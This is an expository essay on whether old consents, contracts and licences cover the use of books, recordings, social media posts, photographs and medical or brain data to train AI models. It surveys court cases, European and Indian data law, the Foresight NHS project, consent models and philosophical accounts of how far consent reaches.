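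Salmons (2024), in *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI*, published an editor's reply to her question about her three books. The editor said that Taylor & Francis had agreements with two AI companies, that these were "consistent with our author agreements", and that the standard contracts did not let authors opt out of a specific use. A more senior editor later said that both companies already had her work and that she could not withdraw it.

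Salmons answered that large language models did not exist when she signed and that she would never have agreed to this use. She also objected that a taxonomy she had developed over many years makes sense only as a whole and that a chatbot might attach her name to a garbled piece of it. She asked to renegotiate.

The publisher's answer holds if the author assigned her copyright. If she only licensed it, the lack of an opt-out does not show that she agreed, because an author does not need to opt out of a use she never granted. Her case may differ from book to book, since some of her contracts were with Stylus, a smaller publisher that Routledge bought. The age of the contracts helps her more with those that list particular rights than with any that transferred all her rights.

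West (2026), in *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships*, lists Wiley, Sage, Oxford and others among the academic publishers that have made or negotiated deals like Taylor & Francis's. West finds that in some cases, and perhaps in all, the publishers did not notify authors. Wiley recorded $23 million from one of its deals.

Cambridge University Press wrote to about 20,000 authors to ask for their consent to AI licensing. It offered a 20% royalty to those who receive royalties, which generally means book authors and not journal authors. Schneider and colleagues calculated that if Cambridge licensed all of the roughly 141,000 books it published between 2014 and 2024 for $5 million and divided the authors' share equally, each book would earn its author about $7.

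At that price, few authors would agree for the money alone, so the main benefit of asking them is that they can refuse. Cambridge's letters also make it harder for other academic publishers to claim that asking is impractical, and those publishers already need authors' contact details to send royalty statements.

### Bartz and Kadrey

All of this assumes that a developer needs a licence. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on the books at issue was fair use. If that view prevails, a developer with a lawful copy of a book can train on it in the United States even if both the author and the publisher object.

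To decide whether copying is fair use, a judge weighs its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, Judge William Alsup found that training had a very different purpose from the books. But he held that Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate websites was not fair use. According to Bruni's *Training on Trial*, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat Meta's use of pirated copies as decisive in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

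The judges disagreed more deeply about market dilution, the theory that AI-written books could flood the market and take sales from human authors without copying any particular book. Alsup rejected the theory as too speculative. Chhabria thought it could succeed, but the authors suing Meta had not produced the evidence. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he required them to win decisively on market harm because he found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it had a new purpose. His ruling covers only the 13 authors who sued, so another author with good sales data might win before Chhabria and lose before Alsup.

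Neither judge was willing to count the licence fees the authors could have charged for training. An author loses a fee only if the law requires a licence, which is the question the judge has to decide. Rights holders hope that actual licensing deals will change this. Rasenberger told Publishers Weekly that the Guild wants AI use to become "part of a licensing regime rather than to be considered fair use". Authors Alliance worries that such deals may narrow fair use for everyone, including university researchers with no budget for licences, if cautious companies pay for uses they could have had for free.

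The argument is now before Judge Stein, who decided the Rosetta case in 2001 and is handling the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. In a brief opposing OpenAI, Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rights holders, told him that robust licensing markets for training already exist and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are poor guides. As evidence of such markets, the HarperCollins addenda could affect authors who never received one.

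No appeals court has yet decided the question for generative AI. Anthropic settled before one could review Alsup's ruling. The writers who lost to Meta, among them Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, asked Chhabria in June 2026 to authorise an appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit, an appeals court based in Philadelphia, has ruled against ROSS, the defunct legal research company, over its use of material from the legal database Westlaw. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect both sides to cite the ruling in generative AI cases.

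If training is fair use, a publisher also cannot forbid it by printing a notice. Penguin Random House now states in its books that nobody may use them to train AI. Klosek and Teremi (2025), in *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, but Fair Use Prevails*, compare this notice to the warnings on old videotapes and argue that it cannot override fair use. The same notice may work in Europe, where it opts the books out of the text and data mining exception.

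Contracts would still matter somewhat. Developers pay publishers for clean files, useful metadata and protection from lawsuits, as well as for permission. A publisher that holds only a licence may also need the author's agreement before it gives a developer copies of the text, regardless of what the developer may lawfully do with them.

### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

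The settlement needed a way to divide the money because the old contracts did not cover AI or damages for it. For trade and university-press books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher, though either could claim a different share if the contract supported it. Educational books had no default, so claimants had to state the shares they believed their contracts gave them. An equal split gives each side about $1,500 per book before legal fees, less than HarperCollins offered for a three-year licence.

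The settlement's default equal split is a compromise and does not decide who owns the right to license training. A publisher with exclusive rights to copy and sell a book is wronged when someone downloads a pirated copy, even if the author kept all the AI rights. Publishers therefore had a better claim to half of this money than they would have to half of a training fee. The literary agents feared that the equal split would become the custom for both, which would be unfortunate. The settlement deals only with past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future.

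### Creative Commons licences

Some authors gave everyone permission in advance. A researcher who published an article in 2015 under Creative Commons' attribution licence (CC BY) allowed anybody to copy, adapt and share it, even commercially, in return for credit. Version 4.0 of the licence, released in 2013, applies to all media and formats "whether now known or hereafter created".

The voice actor could argue that her contract was about selling narration, so "reproduce" had an unstated limit. The researcher can hardly make that argument, because CC BY is meant to let strangers reuse the work in ways its author has not thought of. The licence almost certainly covers the copies a developer makes for training. Its main condition is credit, and how far a developer can meet that condition depends on how it uses the article.

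The attribution condition applies only when someone shares the work with the public. A developer that copies the article to its own servers and trains on it has shared nothing, so it owes no credit at that stage. If it publishes the training set, it can give credit fairly easily with a list of sources or a link to one. Releasing the model amounts to sharing the article only if the model has memorised it. Credit is hardest to give when a chatbot repeats a passage to a user, because the model usually has no record of where the words came from. Schneider and colleagues warn that attribution "may be impossible for certain training uses". That seems right for memorised passages, but it is too pessimistic about published datasets.

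Researchers may care more about credit for their findings than about the credit CC BY requires. West describes attribution as a form of currency in universities, where it affects promotion and tenure. A chatbot that explains a researcher's finding in new words without naming her leaves her without that credit, but it does not break the licence. Copyright does not protect facts, so CC BY never required credit for them. Academic custom requires it, but a chatbot's users may not follow that custom.

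Creative Commons accepts that a developer covered by fair use can ignore the attribution condition in its licences too. In 2025 it began work on "CC signals", which would let people state what they would like from AI developers in return for using their work, such as credit or a contribution to shared resources. In many cases these signals would not be binding.

A stricter licence does not necessarily prevent commercial AI use. UCL Press, an open-access publisher, tells its authors that a non-commercial licence should prevent commercial use, but that exceptions for text and data mining may take precedence in some countries. It also considers AI companies unlikely to make deals with open-access publishers, since the companies can already get the material free. These authors will probably be neither paid nor consulted.

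### Silence as permission

A work can be free to read online without an open licence. MIT, for example, requires its students' theses to be publicly available, and some authors have asked its libraries whether AI companies can train on the theses without consent. In *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI*, Pomerantz considers whether developers could argue that people who do not opt out have given permission.

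The argument for an implied licence comes from cases about search engines. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a blogger knew that he could add a tag to his pages to stop Google from storing and displaying copies, and he chose not to. The court held that he had given Google an implied licence. Another court reached the same result two years later in a suit against Yahoo and Microsoft. Pomerantz infers that such a licence requires an industry practice that makes inaction look like permission, and an owner who knew how to object. Website owners can now use several tools to refuse AI training, including instructions to crawlers in a robots.txt file. She thinks that if these tools become standard, judges may start to treat their absence as consent.

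Other courts have already limited the idea. Meltwater, a media monitoring company, copied excerpts of Associated Press articles and argued that it had an implied licence because the agency had not used robots.txt to keep it out. The judge rejected this in 2013, reasoning that an implied licence needs some sign that both sides intended it, and that it would be unfair to make every owner take steps against copying when the copier could ask. Meltwater had also reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions, so the agency had little reason to think that objecting would work. In a 2021 case about blog articles, an appeals court said that permission for a search engine to index a site does not extend to a company that republishes its contents.

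Pomerantz accepts that training differs from search, because a search engine sends readers to the original, while an AI model may compete with it. Someone who posted an essay in 2015 also had no way to opt out of AI training then, so a developer cannot infer what she wanted from her failure to object. Opt-out tools also work only for people who control the website. A novelist cannot put a robots.txt file on a pirate library, and an academic usually cannot put one on her publisher's site.

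German law lets a publisher treat an author's silence as permission in some cases, but only after notifying her of the new use. Salmons heard nothing from Routledge until she wrote to ask, and by then both AI companies had her books.

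## Personal data: old posts, photographs and medical records

An author whose publisher licenses her books to an AI company can look up the contract she signed, but most people whose posts, photographs or medical records could train a model signed no contract about them, or clicked through a website's terms long ago. In Europe, data-protection law protects these people differently, by tying personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected it. This rule, called purpose limitation, works somewhat like the "research only" promise in the Lovo case, except that nobody has to ask for it.

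### Purpose limitation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". An organisation that wants to use the data for something else must generally get consent, point to a law that allows it, or show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. Suppose European law applied to the voice actor's 2012 recordings, which the company made in order to sell audiobooks:

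1. Any link between the two purposes. Audiobooks and speech models are both businesses in recorded speech, but one does not lead naturally to the other.
2. The context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. A freelance narrator expects her client to sell her narration.
3. The nature of the data. Information about health or religion counts against a new use. Narration is not usually sensitive in this way.
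4. The possible consequences for the person. A general model that sounds like nobody in particular does her little individual harm, while a synthetic version of her voice could take her work.
5. Safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. These help little when the voice itself identifies her.

On these factors, the company could argue that general training is compatible, but it would struggle to defend the synthetic voice. Article 6(4) sets no weights for the factors, so regulators could reasonably disagree about the training.

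The test applies to whoever collected the data. A photo website that sells its archive to a developer is using the pictures for a new purpose, so it must pass the test. A developer that copies public posts from the web is collecting them itself, with training as its purpose from the start. It still needs a legal ground, so disputes about scraping usually concern "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own.

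With suitable safeguards, the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with any purpose for which the data was originally collected, so a hospital can reuse treatment records for a study without assessing the five factors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued draft guidelines on research in April 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, commercially funded work such as a drug company's clinical trial can qualify under these guidelines, but a retailer's analysis of its own sales cannot. A university model that predicts disease would probably count as research, but a commercial chatbot probably would not, particularly if its developer publishes nothing that others could check.

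The rules are stricter for data that an organisation first collected on the basis of consent. If a patient lets a clinic print a photograph of her scar in a leaflet, the clinic can't later decide that training a diagnostic model is a similar enough use, because consent must be specific. Otherwise, she would be treated as having agreed to something nobody asked her about. The research rule does not remove this problem because, as the law firm Pearl Cohen notes, the legal ground for the first use must also suit the later one. This has the slightly odd result that a clinic that asked permission in 2015 may now have less freedom than one that relied on another legal ground and never asked.

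### What the digital omnibus would change

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has not yet changed any of these rules. (A separate part, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, became law in July 2026.) The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027.

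The most disputed provision would let companies develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest. In April the Council's presidency suggested dropping it, arguing in an explanatory note that regulators already accepted this ground for AI and that the GDPR should not single out one technology (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The October text still includes the provision, as Article 88bis.

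noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation". It argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over data that people entered decades ago. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives a calmer reading. The article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which includes the weighing of interests, and people would keep their right to object. That reading fits the wording better, but noyb has a point. A company that can cite an article about AI will find it easier to persuade a judge that its interest deserves weight.

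Article 88bis would provide a legal ground, but it would not make every new purpose compatible with the original one. A company with an old archive would still have to explain how training fits the purpose it collected the data for. *Digital Omnibus*, a legal commentary on the Commission's draft, considers this the real difficulty, because the GDPR requires organisations to set purposes in advance and developers often can't predict what a model will produce.

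Another amendment could matter more for medical records. Cornelißen explains that, under it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data when held by a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. A developer that buys pseudonymised records might then have no duties to the patients under the GDPR if it could not work out who they were.

### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no open-ended ground for processing personal data, such as legitimate interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses consent under section 6 separately from the "legitimate uses" in section 7. Those uses include state benefits, legal duties, medical emergencies, disasters, employment and data that people volunteer for a stated purpose. Commercial AI training is not among them, so a company would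 need its customers' consent to train AI on their private messages.

If people gave consent before the Act existed, an organisation may go on using their data, but it must send them a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable and must stop if they withdraw consent. The old consent remains valid but does not extend to new purposes. The main duties begin in May 2027, under the timetable the government set in November 2025.

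A closed list is easier to apply than a weighing of interests, but it excludes any harmless purpose that the legislature forgot. Exemptions also limit the protection that India's list gives. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and it gives the example of a blogger who posts her views on social media. It also exempts research that meets official standards and leads to no decision about a particular person. The Act would therefore have done little to help an Indian user in the dispute that reached a German court in 2025.

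### Public posts on Facebook and Instagram

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on posts and comments that adults in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. Training would start on 27 May and include posts made long before generative AI. Meta relied on legitimate interest and let users opt out. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the plan.

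The court refused on 23 May, after making only a provisional assessment, as courts do in urgent cases. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training, and that no less intrusive method would work as well because Meta could not fully anonymise so much material. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they recognised that people who had posted before Meta first announced such plans in 2024 could not necessarily have expected this use. But the posts were already open to anyone and to search engines. Meta also said it would remove identifiers such as full names and telephone numbers, and users could keep their posts out by objecting or making them private.

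This reasoning relied heavily on the opt-out, which resembles the German rule that lets an author revoke a grant after notice of a new use. However, the author gets three months, while Meta's users had about six weeks before training began. A user who had lost access to an old account might never have seen Meta's notice. An objection also covered only the user's own posts, so a picture of her at a party in 2011 could still go into training if it was in a friend's public album.

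For sensitive information about such third parties, the court borrowed a rule from search engine cases that requires the operator to act once the person asks for removal. The comparison is weak because people can search for their own names and see what comes up, but they have no similar way to inspect a training set.

Critics also relied on a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not use legitimate interest to justify personalised advertising. The court thought users would not reasonably expect such advertising without their consent, even on a free service. If people did not expect advertising, which they could see, they can hardly have expected AI training. The likely consequences do differ, because advertising profiles single people out while general training extracts patterns from millions of posts, but that doesn't affect what users expected.

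In August 2025 noyb published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany in which only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. The survey is useful evidence that few users welcomed the plan, but weaker evidence about the law, because legitimate interest exists as a legal basis for uses people have not agreed to.

The judges' argument about publicity is fairly strong for a post that its author meant for everyone. It is weaker for a post written for 40 friends by someone who left their account on a "public" setting in 2010. That setting covered only who could read the post, not what Meta itself could do with it.

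### Photobucket's new terms

American users usually have no general law on purpose limitation to rely on, so similar disputes depend on contracts, consumer protection law and state privacy laws. Photobucket, founded in 2003, was once among the most popular websites for storing photographs. By April 2024 only about 2 million people still used it, but it held 13 billion photographs and videos. Its chief executive told Reuters that he was talking to several technology companies about licensing them for AI, at prices from five cents to a dollar per photograph. At five cents each, licensing the whole archive once would bring in $650 million.

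Users sued Photobucket in a proposed class action in a Colorado federal court in December 2024, alleging that it changed its terms that year so that it could sell their pictures for AI training, along with biometric data such as face scans. According to the complaint, Photobucket emailed people with dormant accounts links to reactivate or delete their accounts, but they had to accept the new terms to do either. It allegedly treated those who did not opt out within 45 days as having agreed.

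Kim describes terms of service as "private legislation", because a company can use them to change the rights of millions of people at once. Companies usually reserve the right to amend their terms, and a customer who keeps using a service after a clear notice may well have accepted the amendment. That reasoning doesn't fit someone who uploaded wedding photographs in 2006 and never came back. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer simply by posting a revised contract on its website, since he had no reason to check for changes. Photobucket is in a better position because it sent emails. But many of those addresses must have been abandoned along with the accounts, and if people never saw the offer, their silence is poor evidence that they consented.

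In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The warning was a blog post with no legal force of its own, but the agency had already brought cases over similar policy changes. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' details and then revised its privacy policy to allow it. In 2023 it accused a genetic testing company, 1Health, of changing its policy in a similar way for DNA data it already held.

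The FTC's approach allows companies to change their terms for future data. If Photobucket had applied its new terms only to pictures uploaded after the change, users could have decided whether to upload any. Applying them to pictures users had already uploaded removes that choice. It also takes advantage of how inconvenient it is to move thousands of photographs to another website.

A user's agreement would not bind everyone in the proposed class, which includes people who appear in the pictures but never had an account and so accepted no terms. Illinois also forbids companies to sell biometric identifiers, even with consent. The state's definition excludes photographs, but courts have applied it to face scans that software makes from photographs. Photobucket's liability under that ban may therefore depend on whether it sold scans or only pictures.

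### Foresight and the records of 57 million patients

A medical project in England raised the same problem, though it relied on an official permission rather than a consumer contract. Foresight is a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training a version on the records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England. The records held about 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, hospital visits and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England, which ran the health service, had removed names and other direct identifiers, and the model stayed inside its secure computing system.

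Patients had not consented to the Foresight project, and the arrangements for Covid-19 research did not require their consent. During the pandemic, family doctors (GPs) had supplied patient data for planning and research on Covid-19. NHS England let the Foresight team use the data on that basis and said the work was limited to Covid-19 research. The GP data excluded patients who had told their GP not to share their records, but other patients could not opt out of the project.

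The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent GPs, learned of the model only after its announcement. Their joint committee on technology objected that nobody had consulted it, and questioned whether the training fell within the permission for Covid-19 research. This mattered to GPs because they share legal responsibility for their patients' records. The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. NHS England had paused the project by early June.

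The researchers could fairly say that their question was about Covid-19. The pandemic affected people with every kind of illness, so a study of its effects might need complete medical histories. But the researchers also spoke of predicting many other diseases and helping the health service prevent them. A conventional study of Covid-19 and heart attacks answers one question, whereas Foresight would produce a model that had also learned about diabetes and cancer, and only a rule about access would stop somebody from using it for those diseases. The permission could plausibly cover a conventional study but not the creation of such a model.

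The doctors' bodies were open to research on GP records and have supported OpenSAFELY, a system in which researchers submit code and receive results without seeing individual records. NHS England could have put Foresight to their joint committee before training began, at the risk of little more than a delay.

### Broad consent and the alternatives

Medical researchers often ask for broad consent instead of narrow permissions, so that it covers research nobody has planned yet. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts broad consent when researchers do not know their full purposes at the start, provided there are safeguards. Researchers must still define the area of research as clearly as they can. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that they need additional consent if a later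 project falls outside what participants could reasonably expect.

The practical case for broad consent is strong. Useful studies may need samples given 20 years ago, and many of the donors have since moved or died. Those who answer a new request for consent may be healthier or better educated than those who don't, which can distort the results. Many participants are also happy to help medical research without reading about every project, and an ethics committee can examine each new study for them.

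Its critics reply that people cannot weigh the risks of research that does not exist yet. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers in the early 1990s for what members understood to be a study of diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The consent form was broader, referring to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the blood. The form arguably covered schizophrenia, though hardly migration, but the participants' understanding of the study came from the conversation about diabetes.

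American regulations give institutions such as hospitals a reason not to ask people for consent. Since 2019, researchers have been able to seek broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable samples and data. If a person refuses, an ethics board cannot later waive the need for consent. If nobody asked the person, the board may be able to waive it, and if the institution removes the identifiers, it often needs no consent.

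One alternative is renewed consent, which means asking participants again when a new use appears. This lets them decide about a specific project, but it again raises the problem of people who don't reply. Suppose a biobank has 100,000 participants from 2005, can still reach 60,000, and hears from half of those. It then has no answer from 70,000 people. Counting silence as refusal would lose most of the collection, while counting it as agreement would make asking nearly pointless.

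Dynamic consent is meant to make asking easier by letting participants use a website or app to see proposed projects, choose among them and change their minds. The EDPB allows researchers to combine this with broad consent, so a participant could give broad consent to ordinary heart research but be asked separately about commercial AI. That seems better than asking about every study, because people stop reading constant requests. The approach still works only for participants the institution can reach.

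*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes collective consent for cases where individual requests fail, including the reuse of old data to train generative AI. A randomly chosen assembly, similar in make-up to the people whose data are at stake, would hear from experts and companies, then decide whether to consent for everyone and on what conditions. An assembly could spend several days on Foresight, which no patient would do before clicking a box. It could also consider harms to a whole group, as the Havasupai case required.

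Kyi and colleagues propose this assembly as a future design and have not tested it. One difficulty is that patients who disagree with the majority could be bound by its decision. Union members accept a similar restriction, but they can vote for their leaders. An assembly's approval would be a good reason to let a project go ahead by default, but a poor reason to deny individuals an opt-out, so projects should still offer one where possible.

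### Old consent forms and brain data

Brain recordings are an example of data collected under older consent forms and then used to build foundation models, which train on large mixed datasets and can serve many purposes. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers hide short stretches of a recording, for example from electrodes on the scalp, and the model learns how brain signals behave by predicting the missing parts. One such model then needed only five labelled examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease.

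Hanley and colleagues argue that older technology unintentionally limited what researchers could do with data collected under broad consent. A model that detected seizures needed recordings in which experts had marked the seizures. An epilepsy dataset therefore led mostly to epilepsy tools, which patients might have foreseen even if the form said only "future research". Foundation models do not need these labels, so researchers can now use the same dataset for almost anything under the same consent wording.

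Emotiv, a consumer wellness and neuromarketing company, has already trained a model on hospital brain recordings from Temple University and its own data. Consent terms for brain datasets vary widely. Some forbid attempts to identify people, while others contain phrases as open as "agree for future research on health and disease".

That phrase can reasonably cover a university model for diagnosing epilepsy. It probably also covers a company's diagnostic tool, unless the rest of the form suggested that only academics would use the data. But Hanley and colleagues imagine the university releasing its model to the public and a surveillance firm adapting it to track how stressed employees are at work. The original consent does not cover this use, because monitoring employees for an employer is not research on health, even if measuring stress may involve health in some sense. Neither the patient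 nor the university would have much power to stop this use after release, so the university should apply the limit when it decides how to release the model. It could let outsiders use the model under supervision without giving them a copy.

For old datasets, Hanley and colleagues recommend that developers read the original consent forms and avoid data whose contributors never contemplated AI training, unless they have new authorisation or a "robust justification". When a developer combines datasets, the strictest terms should govern the whole model for now. For example, if a hospital's patients agreed only to non-commercial research on treatments, a model trained on both their data and recordings from a meditation headband could be used only for that research.

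This is a sensible default because nobody can separate the hospital's contribution from the finished model. But it will tempt companies to leave out the datasets with the most careful consent forms in favour of those with the loosest. "Robust justification" is a broad exception, since almost any medical developer can describe a benefit to patients. An independent committee should judge that claim.

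Hanley and colleagues want consent forms to mention general-purpose training and possible commercial or non-medical uses, which would help future participants. Rieger and other neuroscientists, in *Public consultation response* (2026), welcomed the EDPB's attempt to clarify broad consent and the reuse of research data. But researchers cannot learn from new forms or guidelines what a patient in 1998 would have said about a foundation model.

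### Withdrawal after training

Someone who withdraws consent before training can keep her data out of the model, because the developer can still delete them. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so if she consented validly and withdraws after training, she cannot complain that the training took place. She can insist that the developer delete its stored copy of her data, unless it has another legal ground to keep them, and exclude them from the next model. Developers replace their models often, so this exclusion matters more than it may seem.

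Removing her influence from the existing model is much harder. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" at this stage. With one method, SISA, the developer prepares for withdrawals by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used that person's data, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining all 20. The combined system is usually less accurate than one model trained on everything, and developers of large language models do not normally use this method.

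A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block certain outputs. The Council's position on the digital omnibus allows this for sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident. As Cornelißen explains, the company must delete such data if it finds them or, if deletion is technically impossible, stop them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Blocking outputs addresses the harm that most people would notice, such as a chatbot revealing a diagnosis, but it doesn't help someone who objects to contributing to the model at all.

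Regulators can go further and order a company to delete a model when the original use of the data was unlawful. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with them, as well as the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts. In December 2024 the EDPB said that European regulators could likewise order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. Such an order is realistic for a small company with one product. If hundreds of millions of people use a model, a regulator would hesitate to destroy it over one person's photographs, and proportionality would probably require a milder remedy. An individual's withdrawal of consent therefore has the least effect on the largest models.

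It can be hard to ask people for consent again or to let them withdraw. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that companies which adapt an existing model often have no access to the data behind it, so they cannot tell whose data it used or ask those people again. A developer that has released a model for download can't recall the copies. In many old medical archives, the institution has removed the names and destroyed the key that linked them to the recordings, so a patient who wants to withdraw may find that nobody can tell which recording is hers.

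## Ethical theories of how far consent reaches

Philosophers ask what puts one act within a person's consent and another outside it, which statutes and contracts don't explain even though they settle many of these disputes. In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson imagines a man who asks for a kiss, hears an enthusiastic yes, runs out of the room and returns twenty years later to claim it. The permission has surely lapsed, although nobody set a time limit. The voice actor's 2012 release has not lapsed in the same way, because she expected the company to sell her narration for years. But both permissions have unstated limits, and philosophers disagree about where such limits come from.

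### Intention, public meaning and evidence

The fullest treatment is a 2021 book by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, also called *The Scope of Consent*. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard introduces the rival accounts by asking whether a friend who has the owner's permission to stay in her summer house may also bring a dog.

On the mental account, consent is a state of mind. The friend may bring the dog if and only if the owner intends to release the friend from the duty not to. This gives the owner a great deal of control, since she does not have to communicate anything. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend this view in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. They accept that a promise must reach the person it is made to, but deny that consent must. Another account requires both that the owner intend the release and that the friend understand what the owner means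 to allow.

Dougherty rejects both accounts, partly because people make mistakes. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that the dog is a golden retriever, when it is a Labrador. She never meant to allow a Labrador, but the friend may surely bring it. Woodard suggests that defenders of the mental account could reply that the owner did not consent but the friend is blameless. That would mean the friend wrongs the owner by doing what she asked, which is hard to accept.

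Others think that the public meaning of people's words or behaviour fixes the scope of their consent. Manson describes a patient who lets a clinician take her blood but privately cannot bear the touch of anything Scottish. The syringe comes from Scotland, and she could easily mention her aversion but doesn't. On the mental account, the clinician wrongs her, though perhaps blamelessly. If public meaning decides, the clinician does nothing wrong, because the patient never stated her restriction. This is fairer to the clinician, but it can bind people to things they would never knowingly allow. Woodard gives the example of a man who says yes to a sexual act because he misunderstands the slang for it. It is much less plausible that his consent covered the act than that the patient's covered the syringe.

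Dougherty's own view is that scope depends on the evidence about what the person meant to permit. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out the principle in full. Consent covers an act at a given time if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The giver has consented and has not withdrawn the consent.
2. The evidence available to the recipient sufficiently supports the interpretation that the giver meant to allow that act.
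3. The evidence would still support that interpretation after the recipient had made any enquiries they have a duty to make.

On Dougherty's account, evidence about what consent covers counts only if both the giver and the recipient must reasonably accept that it is relevant. This evidence can include words, customs, earlier dealings and knowledge of the person, and no one kind always outweighs the others. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the harm a misunderstanding would cause. Dougherty takes this approach because, in his view, consent matters as a justification the recipient can offer the giver for the act.

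Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle turns a duty to check into part of consent itself. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor is unsure what she meant. The doctor then learns enough about how she speaks for the evidence to become sufficient. On Dougherty's principle, the biopsy comes within her consent only then, although she has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa thinks she had consented all along, so a doctor who went ahead without checking would have been careless toward her but would not have assaulted her.

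That seems right, and it separates two complaints against a company that relies on an old release. The company may go beyond what the release allows, or it may stay within it but still wrong the signer by not bothering to find out what she meant.

Woodard's worry is more practical. Applying the principle takes so much judgement about customs, stakes and reasonableness that people who disagree about them may never settle their dispute. The criticism is fair, although a judge reading an ambiguous contract faces much the same difficulty.

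### The same files under different descriptions

Every account also needs a way to describe the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consent as permission for someone to do something "under a certain description". O'Neill (2001) explains in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent, like belief, is an attitude towards a description, so it does not automatically transfer to other descriptions, even closely related ones. Someone may consent to a genetic test without consenting to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. Similarly, the actor agreed to "recording my voice" and may never have agreed to "making a voice that replaces me", even though the company can make that voice from the same files.

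Taken alone, this argument proves too much, because the patient did not agree to a syringe made in Scotland either. Manson therefore distinguishes agreeing from permitting. People can agree only to what they know about, but they can permit an act without knowing many of its features. The features that matter are those that would make the act wrong without consent. Taking blood needs permission because it punctures the patient's skin, and where the syringe was made does not matter unless she mentions it.

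By this test, the company needs the actor's consent because the product speaks as her, using words she never chose. Recording her narration did not involve that, so her permission to record does not extend to it. "A voice that replaces me" is not quite the right description, because losing work explains only why she minds. The company could also replace her by hiring a cheaper narrator, and it would not need her permission to do that.

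In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) build a general theory on a similar idea. According to the review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), they treat consent as waiving particular obligations. People normally have a duty not to cut one another, and a patient waives that duty for one operation. Open-heart surgery therefore calls for a different standard of consent from checking a pulse. They take the same approach to information, asking what people are doing with it rather than sorting it into categories such as "private" and "genetic".

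This fits the actor's files well. The company holds them lawfully, but that does not show whether she let it train on them or use them to copy her voice.

Manson and O'Neill also argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent is not always better. A clause in the 2012 release allowing the company to "generate new speech in the performer's voice" would have described the important part of the act without mentioning neural networks or any other technology.

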